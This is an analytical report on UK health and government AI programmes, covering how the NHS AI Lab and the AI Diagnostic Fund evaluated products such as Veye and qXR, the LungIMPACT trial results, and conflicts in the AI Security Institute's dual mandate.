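NHS England openly gave the evaluations two purposes. According to its *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award*, they covered safety, accuracy and effectiveness, and also "aimed to accelerate local and national adoption". On another page, NHS England promised to speed products through regulation by building evidence "to demonstrate the effectiveness and safety" of AI in health care. The word "demonstrate" assumes that the AI is effective and safe, but the wording of a publicity page is weak evidence of how anyone behaved. The evaluators' actual brief was neutral. They had to find out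 what the key risks were and how accurate the product was in real use.

The Collaborative's delivery team had a more awkward combination of jobs. It helped hospitals with procurement and project management, and it was to develop payment schemes that would "incentivise initial uptake". It also ran the competition to choose the evaluators, even though a bad evaluation would reflect badly on its own installation work.

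There were safeguards against this. An Evaluation Advisory Group checked the designs, with members from the UK National Screening Committee and from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Where an evaluation was mainly for NICE, a preliminary NICE assessment identified the gaps in the evidence, and the evaluators designed their study to fill them. The Lab had no power to write NICE's guidance, even when it paid for the evidence.

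The evaluators also had their own contracts. Under NHSX's *Funding Agreement for Research Project* (2021), the health secretary agreed to pay London South Bank University's commercial arm to study a heart-scan product made by Ultromics, so the university did not depend on Ultromics for its fee.

### Thirteen products

These are the phase 4 products that received evaluations.

| Product and company | Purpose | Evaluator |
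|---|---|---|
| Veye Lung Nodules (Aidence) | Finds possible lung cancers on CT scans | University of Edinburgh and Hardian Health |
| e-Stroke Suite (Brainomix) | Helps doctors choose stroke treatment | Oxford HIN |
| RITA (Deloitte) | Sorts GPs' referrals to hospital | Unity Insights and University of Surrey |
| Minuteful Kidney (Healthy.io) | Tests urine at home for kidney disease | Midlands and Lancashire CSU |
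| DrDoctor (ICNH) | Predicts missed appointments | London South Bank University |
| Zio patch (iRhythm) | Detects irregular heart rhythms | King's College London |
| Mia (Kheiron) | Reads mammograms | King's College London |
| Optos AI (Optos) | Detects diabetic eye disease | Midlands and Lancashire CSU |
| EchoGo Pro (Ultromics) | Helps diagnose heart disease from stress scans | London South Bank University |
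| DERM (Skin Analytics) | Helps decide who needs skin cancer tests | Unity Insights and University of Surrey |
| eHub (eConsult) | Sorts requests for GP appointments | Swansea University |
| Paige prostate tool (University of Oxford) | Helps find prostate cancer on images | University of York |
| HealthVCF (Zebra Medical Vision) | Finds spine fractures on CT scans | King's College London |

NHS England wrote that it had commissioned evaluations for "all" phase 4 winners, but its list of 13 omits DLCExpert, a radiotherapy planning tool made by Mirada Medical, without explanation. DLCExpert was one of ten first-round phase 4 winners listed earlier in *AI in Health and Care Award*, slides that Bamford, the scheme's deputy director, prepared for applicants in late 2020. The company may have withdrawn, but a reader who saw only the later list would not know that DLCExpert had won.

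Only two of the 13 evaluations were planned as randomised trials, with whole sites assigned at random. NHS England does not name the two in its review of lessons from the evaluations. The other 11 were pre-post studies, which compare results at the same hospitals before and after a product is introduced. Other changes over the same period could also explain any difference in those results.

The evaluators of e-Stroke Suite planned a six-month baseline and a comparison with similar hospitals that did not have the tool. In their interim report, they found a rise in thrombectomy, a procedure in which doctors pull a clot out of a blocked artery, but they could not separate the tool's effect from any rise that may have been happening nationally.

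Suppose the rate rose from 4 to 7 patients in every 100 at hospitals with the tool, and from 4 to 6 at similar hospitals without it. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the tool would appear to add three procedures per 100 patients. Subtracting the increase of two at the other hospitals leaves one. The advisory group told the evaluators to investigate the national trend in their final report.

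NHS England defends the pre-post designs and recommends non-randomised studies for future programmes. It says these studies cope better with hospitals that drop out and let companies update their software during the study. It adds that some products were in use before the Award began, so randomisation was impossible. These are fair points, although a trial can randomise which hospitals get a product and still let the company update it. NHS England also says some projects did not want to delay installation until a trial had assigned the hospitals or finished. In those projects, the wish for adoption directly reduced the quality of the evidence.

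The timing of the contracts made this more likely. The Lab commissioned the evaluators after the panel had picked the winners, when the companies had already settled their deployment plans. NHS England acknowledges that this sometimes limited the choice of hospitals, the time for collecting data and the scope for randomising.

### What the evaluators asked, and what they found

NHS England's review also counts how many of the evaluations shared each main question.

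| Question | Evaluations asking it |
|---|---|
| Is there a valid economic case? | 13 |
| How do patients or clinicians see and use the product? | 10 |
| How accurate is it compared with current care? | 9 |
| How safe is it, and what are the key risks? | 7 |
| Does it affect patients' outcomes? | 7 |
| Do access or results differ between groups of patients? | 2 |

All 13 evaluations had to cover safety as a topic, so the six that had no separate question about it did not ignore it. A study of accuracy, for example, will count missed cancers either way. Still, every team asked whether the product made economic sense, and only about half asked directly how safe it was. This is roughly what one would expect if the evaluations were written for buyers. The low figure for differences between patients is harder to excuse, because NHS England itself warns that biased AI could lead doctors to miss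 illness in disadvantaged groups. NHS England now suggests making inequality a separate topic.

In some projects, the evaluator, the company and NICE also disagreed about how much harm a tool for "operational efficiency" could do if it went wrong. For example, if a program that sorts referrals marks an urgent case as routine, the patient may wait months for a diagnosis.

Some evaluators found that a product's accuracy differed from what the company had reported. This is perhaps the most useful safety finding in the review, and NHS England deserves credit for publishing it. But the review does not include the names of the products or the size of the differences, so a hospital considering one of the 13 products can do little with the information.

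The evaluators of an unnamed product for chest images planned a trial at eight hospitals, four with the product and four without. They recruited only two, which sent fewer images than expected, and feedback indicated that clinicians were not using the output to guide care. The team replaced the trial with a study of past scans and a survey asking 60 clinicians how they would use the product, including what they would do if they disagreed with it. Some of the money saved went to studying barriers to the product's use.

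That was a practical way to rescue the project, but it replaced a measurement of patient outcomes with clinicians' guesses about their own behaviour. A study of barriers may also miss good reasons clinicians had for ignoring the product.

These lessons are based on a review that the consultancy Unity Insights carried out for NHS England between October 2022 and March 2023. At that point, only four of the 13 evaluations had interim results, and the second-round projects were still being planned or had barely started. NHS England calls Unity Insights an independent partner, but it was also a joint evaluator of two of the products, RITA and DERM, which gave it useful experience and a small stake in how the evaluations looked.

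Later findings are less favourable to the products. King's College London evaluated three of them, and its team presented pooled lessons at a conference in November 2025. *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, by Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, reports that many tools performed strongly on their own but had problems in hospitals, for example because they created more extra work than staff could sustain. A product can therefore pass an accuracy test and still make a department worse at its job. The summary does not link the problems to particular tools.

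Bamford had told applicants that the evaluations' outputs "will be published on the NHSX website". The interim reports went to NHS England and, where relevant, to NICE and the screening committee, so people who could act on bad results received them. Hospitals that buy AI products themselves need results for each product, which neither the NHS England review nor the King's summary provides.

### Aidence and the lung nodule software

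Aidence's Veye software marks and measures nodules, small spots in the lung that are occasionally cancer. It runs in the background of the hospital's image system, so the results are ready when a radiologist opens a CT scan. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) examines how staff used Veye. The study was one part of the Award's evaluation, and the other parts covered clinical impact and costs.

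They write that Aidence, the developer, received Award money in 2020 "to undertake a real-world evaluation of its software" and so produce evidence for NICE. NHSX probably paid for the evaluation separately, though, rather than through Aidence. Bamford's slides told applicants to leave evaluation costs out of their bids for this reason, and the Ultromics contract worked that way. But Aidence led the project and stood to gain from the result, and the evaluators needed its help.

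Aidence first helped the researchers find people to interview. Its project manager gave them the names of the staff leading the installation at each hospital, and the researchers asked those staff to suggest others. They did 39 interviews, 22 of them with clinicians and other hospital staff. Another 27 clinicians never replied.

People who lead an installation tend to believe in it, and people who have given up on a tool may not answer emails about it. Suppose that 18 of the 22 people who took part liked the software (82 per cent), but only 9 of the 27 who didn't reply did. The figure among all 49 would then be 55 per cent. The researchers were not trying to measure approval, and interviews are a good way to learn how people work with a tool, though not how many have stopped using it.

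The clinicians were mostly positive about Veye. They found it easy to use and quicker than measuring nodules by hand, and several valued it as a second check. Implementers hoped it would reduce compensation claims for missed nodules, but the researchers note that there was no direct evidence for this. Veye's performance varied between hospitals and between uses. Experts checked its suggestions critically and made up for its weaknesses, while novices used it differently.

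A consultant in the adoption study said that as colleagues grew more confident in the system, they would not necessarily do their usual "extremely in-depth checks". The consultant presented this as a gain in efficiency, and it may be one, but software meant as a second reader can gradually become the only reader if radiologists check less. According to NHS England's review, one evaluator's radiologists found that software had difficulty picking up nodules next to a blood vessel. The software was presumably Veye, the only nodule detector among the 13. Radiologists who trusted it enough to check less might miss a nodule that they would otherwise have caught.

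The researchers interviewed 12 people with long-term chest conditions, recruited with the help of charities, and none had any experience or knowledge of Veye.

Farič and colleagues' paper is fair-minded and reports the software's variable performance in its abstract. The developer's role does not discredit the paper, but it does make the praise in the interviews count for less than the complaints, because interviewees were recruited through people likely to favour the software.

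### Evaluating the whole Lab

Nobody evaluated the Lab as a whole until its final year. An internal review recommended an evaluation in October 2023, and a University of Edinburgh team carried it out between March and December 2024. The researchers read 1,021 documents, held 85 interviews and observed 12 meetings. They published their report in April 2025, after the Lab had closed.

They credited the Lab for bringing together work on regulation, ethics and hospital deployment that would otherwise have been scattered, and for the lessons people shared, including those from failures. They also found early signs of financial returns. The best-known example is a tool that helped staff make urgent treatment decisions. Cresswell and Taylor, in *Maximising the impact of artificial intelligence in health and care*, put its estimated savings at more than £44 million across 150,000 patients, against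 a project cost of £1.25 million.

That is about £293 per patient and a return of 35 to 1. This return may not be typical, because the economists concentrated on mature products whose benefits they could estimate with confidence. They calculated no ratio for projects with no measurable benefit, or none yet. Cresswell and Taylor also credit one project with helping to raise the thrombectomy rate to 10 per cent, but the advisory group's question to the stroke evaluators about national trends applies here too.

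Many projects had no baseline, meaning a record of performance before the AI was introduced. Without one, it is hard to prove a deterioration or even a large improvement. A manager told the researchers that the business case had "promised a lot" but had not led to any baseline measures. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026) describes intense pressure to show rapid progress after ministers' announcements. Managers responded by measuring what was available, often a programme's inputs rather than its outputs, and one policy maker said "they genuinely just want to measure something".

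The report was more cautious than the university's announcement, which refers to the Lab's "transformative impact". In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise*, the researchers warn that outcomes are still coming in. They add that many projects focused on popular areas such as diagnostics over larger needs such as planning resources. This criticism of project selection fits a programme that chose among the products companies wanted to sell.

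The evaluation may not have been fully independent of the Lab. The contract for the work, the Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), required the Lab's team to sign off every deliverable before the university was paid. The Lab could also inspect the work at any time and comment on drafts. One stated purpose of the economic analysis was to "provide assurance to commissioners and sponsors that the programme adds value", even though the analysis was supposed to find out whether it did.

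The evaluators and many of their interviewees also had ties to the programme. Cresswell, Williams and Miguel Bernabeu led three of the main parts of the evaluation, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Independent mixed-methods evaluation of the NHS AI Lab*. All three had worked on the Veye study, so the programme they were judging included their own earlier work. Arden & GEM, which did the economic analysis, has NHS England as a client. Of the 85 people interviewed, 36 were current or former staff of the Lab, NHS England or the health department, and 14 were suppliers.

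Some of this is routine, since most buyers check a report before paying for it, and few people in Britain know enough about AI in hospitals to do this work without having dealt with the programme before. The contract also called for evidence of "success or failure" and of unintended outcomes, good or bad. The published criticisms suggest that the sign-off clause did not stop the team from speaking critically. It would still have been better to give the sign-off to someone outside the Lab.

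### Old NHS problems and new ones

The dual mandate may not explain all these faults. Cresswell and Williams worked on evaluations of two earlier NHS technology programmes, which offer a comparison. The National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and cost £12.7 billion, tried to give every patient an electronic record. The Global Digital Exemplar programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021 with £302 million in funding, paid selected hospitals to improve their digital systems and teach others.

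All three programmes lacked good baselines, had political deadlines and changing leadership, and struggled to connect new systems to old ones. Neither earlier programme was about AI, so these shared problems need no explanation specific to AI or to the Lab's design. The Lab also faced the pandemic and a budget cut of more than 40 per cent.

But the comparison does not fully rule out the dual mandate as a cause, because the older programmes also promoted technology. Ministers had announced them, managers had to show that they were working, and outside researchers evaluated them. If promotion discourages people from recording an honest baseline, it could have done so in all three programmes. A programme that only assessed technology would make a better comparison, but Cresswell and Williams did not have one.

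The lateness of the Lab's evaluation, by contrast, looks more like poor planning than a consequence of having two duties, since a promoter that wanted to improve its results would also benefit from early advice. The Exemplar programme avoided this problem. Its evaluators started in its first year, and their findings fed into its strategy as it went along, whereas the Lab's evaluators had little chance to change anything.

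The faults in the phase 4 evaluations are the ones most plausibly due to the dual aim. The Lab let suppliers lead the projects, chose products before evaluators, and accepted weaker designs when project teams did not want to wait. In each case it put installation first and fitted the study around it. Choosing products before evaluators also has an innocent explanation, because a funder naturally picks a product before hiring someone to study it.

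Moving the evaluations to a separate body would not have fixed this by itself. A separate assessor would probably have arrived after the companies had chosen their hospitals, as the Lab's evaluators did, and with no money to make them change their plans. The Lab had the money, and could have made a randomised design a condition of the phase 4 grants where feasible, or held back part of each grant until the evaluator had a baseline. The Exemplar programme had already set similar conditions, releasing central support only when hospitals showed progress. *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the Edinburgh team now recommends making evidence central to choosing and scaling up technologies. A body that controls the grants is well placed to insist on this.

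## The NHS AI Diagnostic Fund: deployment before the evidence was in

The NHS AI Lab used the AI in Health and Care Award to pay for studies of products it put into hospitals. NHS England's next large scheme, the AI Diagnostic Fund, gave hospitals money to buy AI tools and left most of the evaluation to others. It gave £21 million to 12 imaging networks, regional bodies that coordinate scanning services. Together they covered 66 of England's 124 acute NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. The tools look for lung cancer and other conditions on chest X-rays and CT scans.

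The fund's aim, according to NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*, is to "accelerate the deployment of the most promising AI imaging and decision support tools". Steve Barclay, then health secretary, announced the funding in June 2023. In a trade press article, Digital Health's *Health Secretary*, he wrote that AI must be "safely deployed" but he wanted the NHS to go "much further and faster" in adopting it. He hoped to have the tools in place before winter.

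At the time, NICE was assessing AI software for chest X-rays, and a randomised trial called LungIMPACT was about to start testing one such product. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which distributes government research money, then commissioned an evaluation of the fund itself.

| Date | Rollout | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | LungIMPACT registers its plan |
| June 2023 | Government announces £21 million | |
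| July 2023 | | LungIMPACT begins |
| September 2023 | | NICE asks for more research |
| October 2023 | Trusts learn who will get the money | NIHR commissions its evaluation |
| November 2023 | Contracts due | |
| May 2024 | First hospitals start using the tools | |
| November 2024 | 24 of 66 trusts using them | |
| December 2024 | | First evaluation findings |
| June 2025 | 43 of 66 trusts using them | |
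| March 2026 | | LungIMPACT result and later evaluation findings |
| June 2026 | Government announces £20 million more | |

### What NICE and NHS England had to decide

NICE carried out an early value assessment, a review of whether patients should get a promising technology while researchers collect more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, published on 28 September 2023, covered software that clinicians use when they review X-rays requested by GPs. NICE found no evidence on whether the software helps clinicians spot more cancers in these patients. The software could lead them to miss cancers or order needless CT scans, and it might make them spend longer on each X-ray. NICE concluded that the NHS should not use it "for clinical decision making" until there was more evidence.

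Ministers had already promised the money, so NHS England had to decide which networks would get it, not whether the evidence justified spending it. About a month after the guidance, Digital Health's *AI Diagnostic Fund worth £21m to be shared by 64 NHS trusts* (2023) reported the allocation. Two more trusts joined later. The Society of Radiographers' *AI investment worth £21m to speed up lung cancer diagnosis* (2023) said the tools would be in selected hospitals by the end of the year.

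The fund did not clearly breach NICE's guidance, which allowed access through "company, research or non-core NHS funding". A ring-fenced fund arguably fits that description. NICE also lists the fund among the schemes that should fill the gaps in the evidence, through "in-service evaluations" and national data collection. Some networks also used the tools on inpatients or emergency patients, whom the guidance did not cover.

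The advice against clinical decision making is harder to reconcile with what hospitals did. The programme's rules required staff to read each scan before looking at the AI's reading, and their own view took precedence. But eight of the ten networks that researchers studied had chosen tools that could also prioritise scans, moving suspicious ones to the front of the queue before anyone had read them.

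Suppose 100 X-rays are waiting, ten of them with signs of cancer, and staff can read 50 a day. If staff read them in random order, each has a 50 per cent chance of being read on the first day. If the software moves 30 to the front, including nine of the ten with signs of cancer, staff will read those nine on the first day. The tenth will be among the other 70, of which staff can read only 20 that day, so its chance falls to 29 per cent. A tool can therefore affect a patient's care even if no radiologist ever defers to it.

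### An evaluation of the rollout

NIHR gave the evaluation to a team from University College London, the University of Cambridge and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank. NIHR had no say in the evaluation's design or the decision to publish. The team was not completely separate from the programme, since one author sat on the fund's oversight committee and another, who advised on clinical matters, declared shares in an AI company.

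In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues asked how the networks bought and installed the tools, what helped or hindered them, and what others could learn. Between March and September 2024 they studied 10 of the 12 networks, looking more closely at six trusts in three of those networks. They held 51 interviews with staff and suppliers, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents, including bid scoring and assessments of risks to patients.

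The three networks that researchers followed closely signed contracts in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. Suppliers that lost bids disputed the decisions, in some cases with legal challenges. Networks had no authority to sign on behalf of their trusts, and each trust had its own computer systems and approval forms. The work also fell to staff already stretched by a busy winter. In June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools.

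Trusts spent some of that time on safety, testing the software on old scans or running it in "shadow mode" before anyone used it in practice. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a shadow run at seven trusts in Greater Manchester, which compared three ways of deciding which findings should move an X-ray up the queue. The best method caught about 96 per cent of 1,282 known cancers with visible abnormalities, and would have flagged roughly one in five patients without cancer. Hospitals need this information before they go live, but the fund's original timetable gave them only weeks to gather it.

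Choosing a product was also difficult. Sixteen suppliers bid to the networks in the study, which picked two of them. Some panel members felt unable to tell the bids apart, and interviewees said that equity, which every panel had to consider, generally did not change the choice. Yet the products differ a great deal. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* reports a comparison of seven commercial tools on 5,235 X-rays from GPs' patients at one British centre. Of the about 72 patients with a visible lung cancer, the weakest tool flagged 15 and the strongest 56, though tools that found more cancers often raised many more false alarms. The comparison appeared in 2026, too late for the panels to use.

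None of this measured whether the tools were safe or improved anyone's health. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) lists a question about safety among the first phase's aims, but that question was how hospitals could best measure AI's effects on patients, not what those effects were. The team interviewed no patients. They had hoped to study how staff used the tools, but could not because so few hospitals had started using them.

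The researchers did at least report quickly. They shared findings with the networks during the evaluation and published the Nuffield Trust's *Mixed-method evaluation of implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* in December 2024, without waiting for peer review.

### Baselines and the second phase

NHS England would not release money from the fund unless a trust submitted "benefits metrics" from before it introduced the AI, a condition that the AI Lab's projects had often lacked. Once the tools were in use, trusts had to report every six months.

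Seven of the ten networks struggled to supply the data quickly because it was held in unconnected computer systems. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with three of the evaluators, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson said he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' impact. Their ability to do so had apparently played no part in funding decisions. A funding condition works only if the recipients can meet it, and NHS England could have checked that before choosing them.

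For the second phase, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025) planned to study the effects on patients more directly. In *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, they proposed examining "patient outcomes, safety, and diagnostic accuracy" along with waiting times, costs and the experiences of staff and patients. They would collect detailed data from three trusts and less detailed evidence from up to nine more. They chose the three partly for the quality of their records, so the results may overstate the fund's benefits if trusts with good records also run their X-ray departments well.

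The published findings mostly cover speed and cost. Where the team could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90 per cent of images highly suspicious for cancer. Suspected cancers were more likely than less urgent images to get a report within 24 hours, but staff may already have been reporting suspicious images faster before the AI was introduced. More patients went on to follow-up at some trusts and fewer at others, and the team could not explain why.

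The economists found that the AI saved money and slightly improved health compared with the period just before deployment, though the health gain was "negligible" in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in full health as one. The savings are uncertain because trusts had gaps in their records of installation costs, and any missing costs would make the AI look cheaper than it was. One trust had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

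Staff and patients generally liked the tools, and staff valued them as a second check. But the interview gives no figures for missed cancers or harm to patients, and Nuffield Trust's *Infographic* (2026), published with the findings, says the effect on care and outcomes needs more study. Two and a half years after the money was distributed, the evaluation had described the rollout well but largely had not answered NICE's question about accuracy.

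### The LungIMPACT trial

LungIMPACT tested the use of AI to reorder the queue, which was something most of the networks were buying. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) used qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. They analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs had requested for 86,945 adults.

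Each trust prioritised X-rays on randomly chosen weekdays and kept to the usual order on the others. On prioritisation days, the software immediately alerted staff to any X-ray it classified as abnormal. Randomising by day was meant to balance differences in staffing that could have made one group look faster.

| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | AI prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
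| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (those within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The time to a CT scan, 53 days, is longer than the time to diagnosis because many patients had later scans for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at scans within 14 days. Cancer stage at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

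The paper says the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritisation had no impact. That is fair for CT scans, where the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 per cent faster to 2 per cent slower. It is a little strong for diagnosis, because only 558 patients had lung cancer and the interval runs from 17 per cent faster to 16 per cent slower. The results don't rule out a gain of about a week on a typical wait of 46 days. They do make a large gain unlikely, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of ten days.

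An earlier trial by some of the same researchers had suggested that a large gain was possible. Radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases straight for a CT scan, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. That trial included only 49 cancers, but it sped up the CT scan as well as the report. In LungIMPACT the report still took 34 hours, by which time the patient had gone home. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably the same day. Only 172 patients had the scan on the same day and 477 within 72 hours, split almost evenly between the two groups. In UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*, Woznitza said the bottleneck was everything that happens after the reporting, rather than the reporting itself.

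### AI in both groups

In the LungIMPACT trial, radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the AI's markings on every X-ray, whichever group it was in. The trial therefore compared an early alert with a later one, and can't show whether AI helps staff find cancers they would otherwise miss. The researchers chose this design because a comparison with no AI would have required patients' consent. They considered seeking consent impractical and likely to change how closely staff looked at the images.

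The team did compare the AI's findings with the final reports, and the two disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30 per cent. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended further action on about 5,000. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) Among the disputed X-rays, the AI had marked 5,783 nodules that the experts rejected and 1,306 that they confirmed. That ratio leaves out the X-rays on which the AI and the report agreed, so it overstates the general rate of false alarms. But it is consistent with *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026), which reports that staff at the trial hospitals worried that the software "overcalled" abnormalities and would lead to more people being sent for CT scans.

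Another result favours the AI. In 53 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, the AI had flagged an abnormality but the human reader had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had flagged an abnormality. Staff might have found some of these cancers earlier if they had followed the AI. But the researchers had not originally planned this analysis, and it counts any abnormality, so the AI may have flagged an enlarged heart and missed the tumour. The researchers know of only a few cases in which the human reader made a definite error.

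### Who paid for the trial

NHS England helped pay for LungIMPACT, so the trial does not prove that a body promoting AI should leave others to fund the tests of it. The ISRCTN registry's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023) lists NHS England as a funder alongside the Clatterbridge Cancer Charity. The protocol, Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust's *Impact of immediate AI enabled patient triage to chest CT* (2023), records £3,221,710 from the Clatterbridge Cancer Centre and states that NHS England financed SBRI Healthcare, the innovation programme behind the award. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study aims to investigate tech on lung cancer diagnosis* reports that the NHS Cancer Programme commissioned the work with support from the Accelerated Access Collaborative, which had also run the AI Lab's competition.

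An organisation that was paying hospitals to install AI also funded a trial that found no clinical benefit from one of its main uses, and the result appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The trial's rules probably mattered more than who funded it. The researchers registered their two main outcomes before the first X-ray and kept to them. A statistician analysed the data without input from the investigators, and the chief investigator signed a commitment to publish without unnecessary delay. According to the protocol, the funders had no role in the design, analysis or writing but, confusingly, would be "consulted for the final decision/s regarding any aspects of this study".

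Qure.ai was more involved in the trial than is ideal. It helped write up the protocol and adapted its own software to serve as the trial's database, though according to the protocol it did not influence the design. The company had reason to want a better result, so its involvement gives little reason to doubt this one.

The trial was separate from the fund. It had its own budget, timetable and hospital research staff, and no rollout depended on its result. The NIHR evaluation was similarly independent, and both published findings that must have been unwelcome to NHS England.

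### Results that came after the money

The separate studies did not guide the spending of the £21 million. The plan for LungIMPACT was registered three months before Barclay's announcement, so NHS England was already funding the trial when the government decided to go ahead without its result. The trial was meant to cover 150,000 X-rays at eight trusts and finish in October 2024, but it covered about 98,000 at five and finished in September 2025. If it had finished on time, the result might have reached the 42 trusts that were not yet using AI in November 2024, and they could have left prioritisation switched off.

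There was a case for not waiting. Lung cancer is often fatal when doctors find it late, NICE thought the software showed promise, and hospitals can't learn how a tool works on a busy ward without using it there. But the government could have gathered evidence without delaying the rollout. The trusts were going to start at different times anyway, so NHS England could have set the order at random and compared early starters with those still waiting. Slow contracts would have disrupted that order, but even an imperfect comparison would have been more informative than uneven before-and-after figures.

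Timing was less of an excuse by June 2026, three months after the LungIMPACT trial result. That month, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promised another £20 million through the same fund to put AI for chest X-rays into every English trust by 2029. It calls the technology "proven" without mentioning the trial, and says that more than 4 million patients have had a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear. It also cites early data showing that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously", but does not make clear whether the four-day figure also covers only complex cases.

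A faster all-clear is plausible, since the trial also found quicker reports, and a shorter wait matters to anxious patients. But the trial tested for faster diagnosis and did not find it. The government can fairly reply that it describes the tools as a "second pair of eyes", a use that LungIMPACT did not test. However, that use still lacks a trial of its own, and Woznitza and colleagues advised that deployments in this setting "should not include worklist prioritization". NICE has left its 2023 recommendations unchanged. The announcement reported only the favourable evidence, though in this case the missing result is publicly available.

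### AI that takes notes

The NHS is now also adopting ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, before its evaluation is complete. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes rapid uptake and little evidence on costs or productivity. The team's study of four trusts is due to report in February 2027, by which time many more hospitals may have the tools.

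The evaluators have avoided some of the earlier problems. They will accept a trust only if it can show it has usable data from before the tools arrived, and where possible they will compare consultations with and without AI in the same service. They also intend to say what evidence is still needed before anyone can recommend a national rollout.

But the study mainly measures how long clinicians spend on documentation. It has no patient participants and does not check whether the notes are accurate, so a note that the software drafts quickly but with the wrong drug dose would count as time saved.

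## The UK AI Security Institute: safety testing inside a ministry for growth

NHS England paid to install AI in hospitals and helped pay for research on whether it worked. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most advanced AI models and funds safety research. It does not install AI, and the tasks listed on its website do not include getting anyone to use it. The ministers who oversee the institute do want people to use AI, so the dual mandate belongs to the department, and the institute has only the safety half.

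The institute began in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also promoted AI to businesses and public services. The government abolished DSIT in 2026. It moved AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce, also at the centre of government, must set overall strategy for AI and "unlock the opportunities it holds for growth".

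The conflict predates the move, because DSIT also had both duties. But the Cabinet Office now leads AI adoption across the civil service, so the institute's parent department may want to deploy the models the institute tests. Jade Leung also has roles on both sides. In September 2026 the government announced her appointment as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She can warn the Taskforce early about a dangerous model, but may find it awkward to criticise a rollout she has advised on.

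### From "safety" to "security"

Ministers have always talked about the institute and economic growth together. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opens with AI's potential to raise productivity and improve public services, and the government's determination to "seize these opportunities".

Under its early remit, the AI Safety Institute (2024) planned to test models for misuse, effects on society, the dangers of AI acting on its own and weak safeguards. In one early experiment, a model gave career advice to invented teenagers. It recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent, but 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually suggested becoming a historian.

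In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a statement to Parliament, he said the team had "always focussed on" these priorities and that its work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". "Always" is not quite right, because the career experiment studied bias and the institute had planned more work of that kind.

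Kyle said other parts of DSIT were dealing with bias, through a competition for technical solutions and work on AI assurance (checks that a system does what its maker claims). DSIT has since been broken up. In its account of the changes, the Cabinet Office assigns online safety and disinformation to the culture department but does not mention bias.

The change of name narrowed the institute's work less than it might have. The institute still studies how AI could influence people's views, and in 2026 its website featured a large study of persuasion published in *Science*. But its programme, like that of the AI centre at NIST, now has no obvious place for work on biased loan or recruitment systems.

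The renaming also came with the closest thing the institute has to a duty to promote AI adoption. The UK government announced that a revitalised institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". A year later, in a written answer to a question about risk modelling, the AI minister said that the institute worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

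These statements describe what ministers hope safety work will achieve, and they don't require the institute to do anything differently. When the institute published a research agenda in May 2025, its refined mission was to improve understanding of the most serious risks, according to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) by techUK, the technology industry's trade association.

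### BridgeAI and the products nobody tests

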